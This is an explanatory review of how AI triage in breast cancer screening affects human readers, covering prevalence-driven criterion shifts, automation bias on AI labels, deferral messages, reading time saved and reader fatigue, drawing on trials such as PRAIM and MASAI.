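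Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to lapses of attention rather than to the criterion. They tested 60 people at a prevalence of 10% or 50%. If they are right, a queue with more positive cases could hold reviewers' attention better, and reviewers would find more of the positives without raising more false alarms.

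### A reading list in which half the women had cancer

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues ran the closest experiment to a filtered mammography queue. They took 758 Swedish screening exams from 2010 to 2013, half from women diagnosed with cancer within two years and half from women who stayed healthy. Three breast radiologists shared the double reading and the consensus discussions. They read the whole list without AI and, after a break of at least six weeks, read it again with AI. The researchers compared the decisions from both sessions with those the hospital's radiologists had made on the same exams during ordinary screening.

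The study radiologists were not told how many of the women had cancer. In the session without AI, they recalled 57% of the women, compared with 31% in the original screening. The table gives the results after consensus, with d′ and c calculated from the reported counts under the equal-variance model. The last row shows the AI's own decisions, which did not go through a consensus discussion.

| Condition | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ | Criterion c |
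|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% (232/379) | 98% (373/379) | 2.43 | 0.93 |
| Enriched list, no AI | 81% (307/379) | 67% (255/379) | 1.33 | −0.22 |
| Enriched list, AI shown | 75% (284/379) | 86% (326/379) | 1.75 | 0.20 |
| AI alone | 69% (261/379) | 96% (364/379) | 2.25 | 0.63 |

(The abstract misprints the 373 healthy women cleared in the original screening as 323.)

The radiologists' criterion moved a lot in the predicted direction, from a strong lean towards clearing exams to a slight lean towards flagging them. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed how many cancers the list contained and subconsciously lowered their threshold. Professionals in the blood-cell experiment didn't adjust without feedback, but a radiologist who sees one unmistakable tumour after another hardly needs feedback to realise that the list is unusual.

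A changed criterion can't explain everything, though, because d′ fell by almost half. If the study radiologists had distinguished cancers from healthy exams as well as the original readers did, they could have reached a specificity of about 94% at a sensitivity of 81%, but their specificity was 67%. The original d′ depends on only six false alarms, but even with twice as many it would have been about 2.1.

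Part of the fall in discriminability could come from the equal-variance model, which assumes that the curves for cancers and healthy exams are equally wide. The cancer curve is probably wider, because cancers range from invisible to obvious. If so, a reader who only lowers her cut-off will appear to lose discriminability. But the cancer curve would have to be nearly three times as wide as the healthy one to account for the whole fall.

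The more obvious explanation is that the study radiologists had less information. They had no earlier mammograms, biopsy history or other patient details, while the original readers knew about past biopsies and any symptoms the women had reported. The study radiologists were also different people from the original readers, and their decisions affected no patients. In the Boston study, the same calculation gives a higher d′ at high prevalence (1.79 compared with 1.37), and the pooled experiments show no reliable change in either direction. The evidence therefore doesn't show that enrichment itself makes radiologists worse at telling cancers from healthy exams.

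Under the equal-variance model, the likelihood ratio at a reader's cut-off is e raised to the power c × d′. This ratio fell about 13-fold, from about 9.7 in the original screening to 0.75 on the enriched list. If cancer was roughly as common in the original screening as in PRAIM, an ideal reader's ratio would have fallen about 160-fold, so the radiologists moved about half as far as an ideal reader on a logarithmic scale. This estimate is rough because the other differences between the two settings also affect it.

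In the second session, the radiologists saw the score that the AI, Lunit's Insight MMG, gave each exam, and marks on the image wherever the score was at least 10 out of 100. A score of 40 or more counted as positive, a threshold that earlier work had set to match the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening. The AI's threshold for flagging an exam was therefore much higher than the one the radiologists had come to use, and seeing the AI's results moved their threshold back towards it.

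Nearly all the changes were from positive to negative. The two radiologists who shared one reading position changed 66 exams to negative and 2 to positive, and the radiologist in the other position changed 102 to negative and 4 to positive. Most of the changes to negative involved exams that the readers had placed in the lowest suspicious category, and readers made them more often for subtle signs, such as distorted tissue, than for calcifications. Between 62% and 69% of the changes to negative were correct. After consensus, the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had found without AI and found 16 that they had missed without it, while their false alarms fell from 124 to 53.

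The AI also seems to have helped the radiologists tell positive exams from negative ones, since their d′ rose from 1.33 to 1.75. That was still below the AI's own 2.25, so the radiologists used only part of the information the AI offered. The session with AI always came second, so practice may have contributed to both the higher d′ and the fall in average reading time from 21 to 13 seconds.

In a triage system, the AI's threshold matters as much as the mix of exams. An AI calibrated for ordinary screening can undo much of the effect that a higher share of cancers has on readers, which may be helpful or harmful. If a programme wants readers to be more willing to recall women from the high-risk queue, showing them AI results at the ordinary threshold will work against that aim.

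### An experiment in which the common class suffered

In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) studied systems that learn to defer hard cases to a person. They first showed that deferral can greatly change prevalence, although it had barely done so in the Dutch mammography study. In a set of chest X-rays, collapsed lungs made up 3.2% of the training images. Three deferral methods each passed about 10% of the scans to a person, and those scans included 38% to 48% of the collapsed lungs. Collapsed lungs were therefore about four to five times as common in the deferred scans as in the full set.

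The researchers then tested how an unbalanced mix of cases affects people's judgments. They asked 226 online volunteers to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or non-smooth, and told them that an AI model had deferred the images to a human. Smooth galaxies made up 90%, 50% or 10% of the images, depending on the group. Volunteers didn't know the proportions and got no feedback. The figures marked "about" in the table are calculated from the reported averages.

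| Queue | Correct on smooth galaxies | Correct on non-smooth galaxies | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 50% smooth | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 10% smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

Volunteers did worst on whichever class of galaxy was most common, whereas the prevalence effect predicts that people miss rare items more often. Their ability to tell the classes apart barely differed between the groups (d′ was about 1.2 to 1.4), but they became less willing to answer "smooth" as smooth galaxies became more common (the criterion rose from −0.2 to 0.4). In other prevalence experiments, the criterion shifts in the opposite direction.

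The overall averages differ by about ten points, but the group had no significant effect in the main statistical model (p = 0.735). That model's main effect gives both classes equal weight, so the gain on the rare class offsets the loss on the common one. The raw averages, which are more relevant to a real queue, count every image equally, and 90% of the images in a 90/10 queue belong to the class on which people did badly. The group did have a significant effect (p = 0.007) in another of the paper's models, which ignores the class of the image.

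Pesenti and colleagues suggest that the cause is the "test-taker's effect". A student who has answered "B" five times in a row begins to doubt that the next answer can also be "B", and changes it to make the pattern look more random. The volunteers may likewise have expected a fairly even mix and become suspicious of long runs. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers looked only at trials where people switched from their previous answer. In the lopsided groups, the longer the run before a switch, the more likely the switch was to be wrong. The balanced group showed no such decline. (The main text and the appendix disagree on whether run length had a significant effect across all groups, but they agree that the groups differed.)

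This is weak evidence for the test-taker's effect, because the same pattern would appear in people who paid no attention to runs. In a queue that is 90% smooth, long runs are mostly runs of "smooth", so a switch after a long run is mostly a switch to "non-smooth", which is usually wrong. If a volunteer judged every image independently, with the average accuracies in the top row of the table, about 64% of her switches after a single answer would be correct, compared with 43% after a run of five.

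Experiments on "prevalence-induced concept change", which Lyu and colleagues describe, suggest another explanation. Participants who judge a series of blue and purple dots without feedback start to call more of the ambiguous dots blue when blue dots become rare. This reversal of the prevalence effect is most reliable when people get no feedback, don't know the base rate and have no clear standard for telling the two categories apart. The galaxy task fits that description because the volunteers got no feedback and didn't know the base rate, and galaxies vary gradually from smooth to non-smooth.

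Unlike these volunteers, radiologists have firm expectations about how rare cancer is and years of practice in recognising it. The galaxy result is more worrying for newer review work, where people judge borderline cases, seldom learn the outcome and don't know what mix of cases the AI is sending them. A reviewer who assumes an even mix when most of her queue is positive may doubt her correct judgements and change them. One remedy Pesenti and colleagues propose is to tell reviewers that the mix may be uneven.

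### Modest enrichment and the low-risk pile

None of these experiments tested the change that a screening filter makes, from about 6 cancers per 1,000 exams to 14. This change matters if readers respond to odds, as they should in theory, because the odds rise 2.3-fold. But if they respond to the difference in percentage points, they may not notice it, because it is less than one point. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shift grew by about 0.05 standard deviations for each additional percentage point of difference in prevalence, which would make the filter's effect negligible. But every comparison they pooled had a gap of at least 25 points, and few of the studies used a prevalence below 1%, so their trend doesn't establish how readers would respond to the filter.

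The theory gives a rough idea of the largest shift that would make sense. If the average German radiologist adjusted fully to PRAIM's remaining queue, her sensitivity would rise from 87% to about 93% and her specificity would fall from 93% to about 88%. For every 1,000 exams in that queue, she would flag less than one additional cancer and about 50 additional healthy women, whose exams the consensus conference would have to review. If she adjusted only half as much, roughly as the Swedish radiologists did, she would flag about 22 additional healthy women per 1,000 exams and one additional cancer in every 2,000 to 3,000 exams. AITIC's rise in recalls is in the predicted direction, but the AI's marks could also have caused it.

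The low-risk pile could change a reader's behaviour much more, because a filter that roughly doubles the prevalence in one pile can leave almost no cancers in the other. Among PRAIM's normal-tagged exams, the odds against a detected cancer were about 5,800 to 1, so the ideal threshold is 37 times as high as for the full stream. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues predict that readers of a low-risk list will become less sensitive and more specific. If the German radiologist adjusted fully, she would flag only about 2 in every 1,000 healthy women, and her sensitivity would fall to about 41%.

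She would have good reason not to go that far, because the calculation treats the AI's tag and her own impression as independent evidence when both come from the same image. If an exam looks normal to her for the same reasons that the software tagged it normal, a full adjustment counts those reasons twice. PRAIM's radiologists adjusted much less than that. When at least one reader used the AI viewer, they still recalled at least 7 in every 1,000 women whose exams the AI had tagged normal, even after the consensus conference had dismissed many of the readers' suspicions.

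Being too reluctant to recall women with low scores would be risky in MASAI, where those exams had no second reader. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, note that the trial's first results showed no effect of AI on recalls or false positives. But those totals cover all exams, so they could stay level even if radiologists recalled fewer women with low scores and more with high ones.

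## Do reviewers anchor on the AI's preliminary label?

Reviewers rely on the AI's label, and they make more mistakes when it is wrong. The most worrying errors in the experiments came when the AI gave no warning. Radiologists were much less likely to find a cancer that the AI had missed, and hospital clinicians left more patients untreated when the AI abstained from giving a label. But these experiments contained far more wrong or withheld labels than a screening programme would, and PRAIM's data on routine screening don't establish whether the same happens there.

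### When a reader should follow the label

Readers can reasonably take the label into account. Cancer was so much rarer among exams tagged normal in PRAIM that a reader should need stronger evidence to suspect it in those exams.

Suppose she recalls any woman whose chance of cancer is above 1%, and she notices a faint shadow that is 50 times as common in exams with cancer as in healthy ones. Among all exams, the shadow raises the chance of cancer from 0.6% to about 24%. In an exam tagged normal, it raises the chance from 0.017% to about 0.9%, and she is right to let it go. A shadow that is 500 times as common in cancers would raise the chance to about 8% even in a tagged exam, and she should recall the woman. (As before, treating the tag and her impression as independent overstates how far she should move.)

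Automation bias begins when she dismisses the second shadow too, or looks too briefly to notice it. Psychologists describe a similar error, anchoring, in which people stay too close to the first estimate they see.

How often people follow wrong advice doesn't show whether they rely on advice too much or too little. Someone who weighs generally good advice correctly will still sometimes follow it when it is wrong. Judging over-reliance also requires knowing how often the advice was right and how well the person would have done without it.

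### Wrong suggestions and experience

In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, the standard categories for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last column of the table covers those 40 mammograms.

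| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

A radiologist who copied every AI suggestion would have been right on 70% of the test mammograms, which is better than the two less experienced groups did and about as good as the most experienced group. By this measure, the less experienced radiologists would have done better by relying on the AI more. Their accuracy suffered because they seldom recognised which suggestions were wrong.

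Copying the AI's category would be a bad policy in a clinic, because some wrong categories send a woman with cancer home while others make no difference to her care. The gap between the columns also includes the help radiologists got from correct suggestions, so it overstates the harm from wrong ones. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the experiment measured responses to a simulated product, so its figures can't be applied directly to practice.

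Experience seems to protect readers best against false alarms. When the supposed AI suggested too high a category, the inexperienced radiologists' average bias was more than three times that of the very experienced ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar pattern among nine readers of brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans with a false AI finding as unremarkable when they read without AI, but only 23% when they saw the finding. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable with or without it.

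### When the AI misses a cancer

Experience may offer less protection when the AI fails to mark a cancer. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the British screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with marks from Lunit's system. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 of the 40 exams that contained one. On those 14 exams, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

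The AI had also wrongly flagged 14 healthy women. On their exams, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% to 39% with AI, whereas automation bias would have lowered it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy woman whose mammogram carried three AI marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall her when they read without AI, but only two did when they saw the marks. Low scores like these may have reassured the readers, as Lunit's scores seem to have reassured the Swedish radiologists in Al-Bazzaz's study.

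The readers therefore became less willing to recall women in both groups of exams, and this reluctance could explain part of the fall in sensitivity. If their threshold for recall had risen only as much for the missed cancers as for the healthy exams, sensitivity would have dropped to about 51% under the equal-variance model. The missing marks could explain the further fall to 39%. This calculation is rough because it uses medians from ten readers on small sets of exams. The session without AI always came first, so practice or familiarity could have affected the second.

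Eye tracking showed that the readers also searched a little less actively. On the cancers the AI had missed, they made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI, compared with 0.47 without. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane attributes the missed cancers to this less active search. But a 6% drop in fixation rate seems too small to explain why sensitivity fell by almost half. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and judged it harmless.

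Radiologists can search less of an image with AI and still read it more accurately. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists who read 150 exams, half of them with cancer, both with and without AI (*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 2025). With AI, the radiologists looked at 9.5% of the breast area, compared with 11.1% without it, but spent longer on the part that contained the lesion (5.4 seconds, compared with 4.4). Their average AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, and reading time hardly changed.

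These radiologists arguably trusted the AI too little. Jeremy Wolfe, who wrote an editorial on the study, noted that the AI alone did better than the radiologists with AI, and concluded that they "could have had more faith in this AI in this situation" (quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*). The same radiologists can easily give an AI too little weight on most exams and too much on the few it gets wrong, because they can't tell which those are.

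How much this matters depends on how many cancers the AI misses. Taib's test set was designed so that the AI missed 35% of them. If an AI missed 10%, and readers' sensitivity to those cancers fell by 32 percentage points, readers would miss about 3 more of every 100 cancers. The AI would offset this if it raised their sensitivity to the other 90% by about 4 points. But under triage, the cancers an AI misses are among the low-scoring exams, which had only one reader in MASAI.

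### When the AI withholds its view

One apparent remedy is to hide the AI's opinion when it is likely to be wrong, which researchers call selective prediction. Simulations of this approach usually assume that people who don't see the AI's opinion on a case decide as they would if there were no AI.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 hospital clinicians in nine American states. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can be caused by pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or any combination of them. They decided whether to give the standard treatment for each of these conditions. Each clinician assessed three patients without AI and then six with it.

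The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see all the AI's predictions or only some, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of the rest. They used the patients' true diagnoses to identify and hide every wrong prediction. They also hid a few correct ones, about 11% of those hidden, to imitate an imperfect system. The table covers only decisions where the researchers had marked the AI's prediction as potentially harmful.

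| What the clinician saw | Correct decisions | Ill patients left untreated | Treated without need |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's prediction, usually wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the prediction eliminated the increase in unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still left patients who needed treatment untreated about as often as when the AI showed its usually wrong predictions. Many seem to have taken a withheld prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to tick a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Jabbour and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the conditions the AI did comment on came to mind more easily. A clinician who sees that heart failure is likely may also think this explains the breathlessness and stop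 looking for pneumonia.

The cases without AI always came first, so the comparison with them is weaker than the randomised comparison between the two AI groups. The rise in untreated patients was 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool and 2 points among those who had. The study was too small to test that difference, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians. Even so, clinicians may learn with experience what a deferral means.

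An earlier experiment found that telling people that an AI had deferred to them could help. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) showed 198 online participants 80 photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti and asked whether each contained an animal. The AI had deferred on all 80, and the researchers chose them so that its hidden prediction was right for exactly half. Each participant saw 20 photographs under each of four conditions. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the reported averages.

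| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Not told that the AI deferred | 58.4% correct | about 56% correct |
| Told that the AI deferred | 61.9% correct | about 59% correct |

Bondi and colleagues think the notice helped because participants took it as a sign that the photograph was difficult, so they concentrated harder. Jabbour's clinicians also rated cases as harder when the AI deferred, but they didn't make better decisions. One difference is that Bondi's participants had a single question, which the AI either answered or didn't, while Jabbour's clinicians saw the AI's opinion on some conditions and not on others. A mammogram with only one area marked is more like Jabbour's study, and accuracy on the unmarked areas could suffer for the same reason.

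Showing the AI's prediction made Bondi's participants less accurate on average, because wrong predictions lowered accuracy more than correct ones raised it. Compared with seeing no message, seeing only the prediction lowered their accuracy by 8.7 percentage points on photographs where the AI was wrong and raised it by 5.1 points where the AI was right. Photographs that were difficult for the AI tended to be difficult for people too. Where the AI was right, most participants already agreed with it, so showing its prediction could correct few answers.

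At those rates, showing the prediction helps only if it is right more than about 63% of the time. In the full set of test photographs, the AI was right on 97.8% of the cases it decided itself but only 57.7% of those it deferred. A system that keeps the cases it is good at will leave people with the cases where its predictions are least accurate. A reviewer who knows only the AI's overall accuracy will therefore give its label too much weight in a queue of deferred cases. The AI in the Dutch deferral study was also less accurate on the mammograms it passed to radiologists.

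### PRAIM's tagged-normal exams

PRAIM offers limited evidence of what a "normal" tag does in routine screening. The AI scored every exam, including those in the control group, so the exams it tagged normal can be compared between groups. The rates below are calculated from the counts Eisemann and colleagues report.

| Exams tagged normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
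| Consensus conferences per 1,000 | 51.9 | 50.9 |
| Recalls per 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Biopsies per 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers per 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Radiologists found 20 cancers in the AI group. At the control group's rate, they would have found 36. The tag may have made them miss cancers, but the counts are small. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in 15.

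Recalls were slightly more common in the AI group, which also doesn't fit simple anchoring. Radiologists who trusted the tag too much should have recalled fewer women, and Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag might reduce false alarms in this way. Radiologists may have overlooked subtle cancers while still recalling women for conspicuous but harmless findings, but nothing in the data shows this.

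Self-selection is a bigger problem than chance, because radiologists chose their viewer exam by exam. As with PRAIM's raw totals, the higher recall rate may reflect which radiologists used the AI viewer. That viewer also lacked some features that help with suspicious images, and consensus conferences ran more smoothly when everyone had used the same software. A radiologist who noticed something odd in a tagged exam therefore had reason to switch to her usual viewer. If the other reader had also used standard software, any cancer she found would then count towards the control group, lowering the AI group's total even though nobody had missed a cancer. But such switching should also have raised the control group's recall rate, which was lower than the AI group's.

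The two groups also don't cleanly separate radiologists who saw the tag from those who didn't. In 59% of all exams in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer, so the other could have caught a cancer that the first overlooked. Some control exams may have had a reader who saw the tag and then switched viewers. The shorter reading times on tagged exams don't show whether radiologists anchored on the tag, because the images were also easier and the researchers couldn't record times in the control group.

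Even if the tag caused the whole gap, it would have reduced detection by about one cancer per 9,600 tagged exams, or 16 cancers in total. The follow-up on interval cancers should help because it may reveal cancers that readers overlooked in tagged exams, but it won't remove the self-selection.

### Changing when and how the label appears

Experts most readily recommend having the reader judge each case before seeing the AI's label. Pesapane calls this "the cheapest available protection" against anchoring on someone else's answer, but his own group's experiment gives it little support. In that experiment, reported in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* by Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, six breast radiologists reviewed 200 mammograms. The researchers left 70% of the AI's outputs unchanged and manipulated the rest without telling the radiologists, according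 to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*.

When the manipulated AI output came first, the radiologists followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When it came after their own reading, they changed a correct judgement to match it in 61 of 180 (33.9%). The difference could easily be due to chance. The first figure may include errors the radiologists would have made anyway, so it could exaggerate the harm of showing the label first.

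Conti and colleagues report that reading before seeing the AI's marks raises sensitivity but can increase false alarms and reading time, while reading with the marks from the start improves both sensitivity and specificity and saves time. MASAI combined the two approaches, with radiologists seeing the AI's score immediately but its marks only at the end. Gommers's group is now testing whether AI support works better when it appears immediately or only on request.

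Bondi's experiment gives some support for hiding the label altogether, since participants who knew that the AI had deferred did about 3 points better without its prediction. In screening, though, hiding the score would also remove the "beneficial bias" that MASAI's designers wanted, and readers would recall healthy women whom they could have cleared with the score. A programme could avoid this by hiding the score from the first readers and showing it to the consensus conference, where radiologists would weigh it against judgements already recorded.

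A third option is to show the AI's opinion only when it disagrees with the reader. PRAIM's safety net did this, and radiologists accepted about half of its warnings. Eisemann and colleagues don't yet know how often the radiologists were right to reject the others. PRAIM tested the safety net only together with the "normal" tag, so its results don't show what effect the warnings would have alone. More importantly, these warnings can catch only the reader's mistakes. If the AI misses a cancer, no warning appears, and the reader may take that as agreement. This kind of AI error did the most damage in Taib's experiment.

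In the Milan study, explanations helped more than changing the order of reading. When the radiologists also saw a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that most influenced the AI, both kinds of error fell by about half, to around 17%. The study had only six readers, so the result needs repeating. Pesapane warns that such a map shows where the AI found something but not why, and can make a wrong answer more convincing. It may also be of little use for a cancer the AI missed, because it could draw attention elsewhere.

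According to RSNA, Dratsch has proposed showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reaches its results and making them feel accountable for their decisions. His experiment didn't test any of these measures. Paola Clauser, a Viennese radiologist quoted in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of exams that represents its own patients. For a triaged queue, this test would have to measure the AI's accuracy separately on the exams that people still read, because radiologists can't otherwise know how much weight to give the label.

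## Does a queue without easy cases take longer per case and tire reviewers more?

A filtered queue takes longer per case because the exams the AI removes are mostly quick ones. In PRAIM, exams not tagged normal took a third longer to read than the average exam, so removing the tagged ones would reduce reading time by a smaller percentage than it reduces the number of exams. It is much less certain whether such a queue also tires reviewers more. Readers in the English screening programme did not miss more cancers later in long sessions, but their lists were unfiltered.

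### Reading times in PRAIM

Eisemann and colleagues could time readings only in the AI group. The median was 16 seconds for exams tagged normal, 30 seconds for exams with no label, and 99 seconds for "safety net" exams, presumably because the radiologist looked again after an alert. Calculating the time saved requires means, since medians don't add up to a total. The mean was 39 seconds for exams tagged normal and 67 seconds for all the others.

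| Exams in the AI group | Share of exams | Mean reading time | Time per 100 exams in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged normal | 59.4% | 39 s | 39 min |
| Not tagged normal | 40.6% | 67 s | 45 min |
| All | 100% | 50 s | 84 min |

Closing the tagged exams would remove 59.4% of the exams but only 46% of the reading time. In general, if a filter removes a fraction f of the cases, and those cases take r times as long as the rest, the share of time saved is

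f × r / (f × r + 1 − f)

Here r is 39/67, or 0.58.

This calculation assumes that radiologists would spend as long on each remaining exam as before. If they took 10% longer, the saving would shrink to 41%. If they took 85% longer, or about 124 seconds per exam, there would be no saving.

The timings are rough. Some radiologists used the AI viewer mainly for tagged exams, so the two means may come from different mixes of readers. The tag itself may also have sped up reading. If it did, a hospital that went straight from reading without AI to closing these exams would save more than 46%.

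A few very long readings also raise the means considerably. The Norwegian study *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* excluded readings of more than 10 minutes, assuming that the radiologist had been interrupted or had forgotten to log out. These were only 0.6% of all readings, but excluding them cut the mean from 48 to 41 seconds, while the median stayed at 25.

MASAI and AITIC measured their workload reductions of 44% and 64% in readings, so these figures probably overstate the hours saved. Hours can also fall less than readings if a programme uses the saved time for better images. AuntMinnie reports a simulation from Córdoba in which AI triage accompanied a switch from mammography to tomosynthesis. Readings fell by 72%, from 31,974 to 8,830, but reading time fell by only 30%, from 222 to 156 hours. The average reading went from 25 seconds to 64, mainly because tomosynthesis,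 which produces hundreds of views per exam, takes longer to read. RSNA's *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs* also describes tomosynthesis as more cognitively taxing.

### How much of a radiologist's job is screen-reading

Even a large cut in the time spent reading screening exams may barely reduce a radiologist's total workload. The Norwegian study collected staffing figures from all 16 of the country's breast centres, where 95 radiologists filled 70.7 full-time positions in 2024. They double-read about 247,000 screening exams, which at one minute per reading took 6.5 working years, or 9% of their total time. They spent much of the rest on tasks such as diagnosing women with symptoms.

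Replacing one of the two readers with AI would save 3.3 working years, or 4.5% of the total workload, which the researchers call a low to moderate impact. The saving would vary between centres, because screen-reading took up 5% of radiologists' time at one centre and 21% at another. Even the largest centres would save only about a third of one position.

The actual saving could be smaller. The researchers assumed one minute per reading to avoid underestimating the work. At the measured mean of 41 seconds, the saving would be about 2.2 working years. They also assumed that AI would replace one reader on every exam, which removes quick and slow readings equally. If a triage system instead removed the easier half of the readings, and those took 58% as long as the rest, as in PRAIM, it would save 37% of reading time, or a little over 3% of the radiologists' total work.

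Extra recalls can quickly use up the reading time saved, since each takes about an hour of a radiologist's time. If AI raised the Norwegian recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5%, follow-up examinations would take 10.8 working years instead of 6.2, an increase larger than the 3.3 working years saved on reading. On the study's figures, extra recalls would cancel the saving at a recall rate of about 4.9%. A rise of 0.7 percentage points, as in AITIC, would use up about 1.4 of the 3.3 working years.

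### Boredom and strain

Reviewers can tire from boredom or from strain. Boredom sets in when people watch for something that rarely happens. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two positions instead of one. They started missing jumps after about half an hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Strain comes from making one hard judgement after another without a rest. According to some theories, the vigilance decrement comes from this kind of overload rather than from boredom.

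Triage should make reading less boring but more of a strain. PRAIM's counts and reading times give a rough idea of how much. At the AI group's average pace, a radiologist reading every exam encounters a detectable cancer about every 130 minutes. If the AI closed the tagged exams and her pace on the others stayed the same, she would encounter one about every 70 minutes. The number of exams that go on to a consensus conference would rise from about 9 to 12 per hour.

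So boredom wouldn't disappear, since she would still read for more than an hour between cancers, and difficult decisions would come about a third more often. Dewis found that people miss rare targets because their minds wander, which suggests that a queue with a higher share of cancers could help her concentrate. But the quick exams she no longer reads may have given her short rests.

How tired a reviewer is at the end of the day depends on how the screening programme uses the time the AI saves. In PRAIM's AI group, the AI tagged a quarter of the exams that went to a consensus conference as normal. If the AI closed the exams it tagged normal and the number of women screened stayed the same, a reviewer would make about a quarter fewer hard decisions, but in little more than half the hours. If the programme filled the freed hours with more screening exams, she would make more hard decisions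 than before.

### Long sessions in ordinary screening

If screening readers became less alert as they worked through a batch (a vigilance decrement), hospitals could limit the damage by having the two readers go through each batch in opposite orders, so that they would not both be least alert on the same exams. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested this at 46 English screening centres. Software randomly assigned 37,688 batches, with a median of 35 women each, to be read in the same order or in opposite orders. The trial covered 1,194,147 women and 360 readers.

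Changing the order made no difference. Readers detected cancer in 0.88% of women when the two readers used opposite orders and 0.87% when they used the same order, and the confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than about 4 cancers per 10,000 women. Recalls and disagreements between readers were also almost the same. In most centres, the second reader could look up the first reader's decision, but the result was no different in the 16 centres that hid it.

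The method failed because it was meant to correct a decline in detection that didn't occur. Individual readers were about as likely to detect cancer in the 40th exam of a batch as in the first. Their recall rate did fall, from 6.4% to 4.6%, so they raised fewer false alarms as they went on.

Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, extended the analysis to longer sessions. They joined up batches that a reader had examined without a break of at least 20 minutes, and followed performance over as many as 200 exams. They also counted cancers that appeared within three years of a negative screen, which allowed them to measure sensitivity. It didn't change significantly during a session. The other measures did:

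| Position since the last break | Recall rate | Mean time per exam |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.7% | 74 s |
| 100th exam | 3.7% | 61 s |
| 200th exam | 3.2% | 55 s |

The readers seem to have become more reluctant to recall women and quicker to stop searching, without getting worse at telling cancers from healthy exams. Taylor-Phillips's team compares this shift with the prevalence effect. A break partly reversed the shift, and a night away from reading reversed more of it.

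The same pattern appeared when readers worked through batches in reverse, so hospitals putting the more suspicious exams first didn't cause it. It also appeared in sessions of every length. But readers could take a break when they felt tired, so the data don't show what happens to a reader who has to continue. Neither analysis measured how tired the readers felt.

Norwegian data are less reassuring. *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) analysed 2.9 million screen readings and found that both true and false positives became less common later in a batch. In the 2024 English analysis, radiologists found 0.2 fewer cancers and raised about 10 fewer false alarms per 1,000 exams over the first 100 exams. That is one missed cancer for every 50 false alarms avoided. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, as in the earlier example of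 the ideal threshold, the missed cancers outweigh the avoided false alarms, although a second reader may catch some of those cancers.

If the filter shortens reading sessions, a larger share of exams will fall near the start of a session, when readers recall more women. Based on the English figures, cutting a session from 100 exams to 40 would raise a reader's average recall rate from about 4.0% to about 4.3%, even if the mix of exams stayed the same. This might explain a small part of the rise in recalls under triage. A programme could avoid this effect by combining several filtered lists into one long session.

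### Sessions with harder cases

The English readers' good performance may not carry over to a queue with few easy exams. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which a large share of the images contain something to find. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014) reanalysed six of these in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*. Participants read 27 to 100 mammograms, chest scans or other X-rays per session. The 2024 English analysis cites this work as evidence that a vigilance decrement can occur in medical image reading, but notes that people may behave differently when they know they are in an experiment and no patient is at risk.

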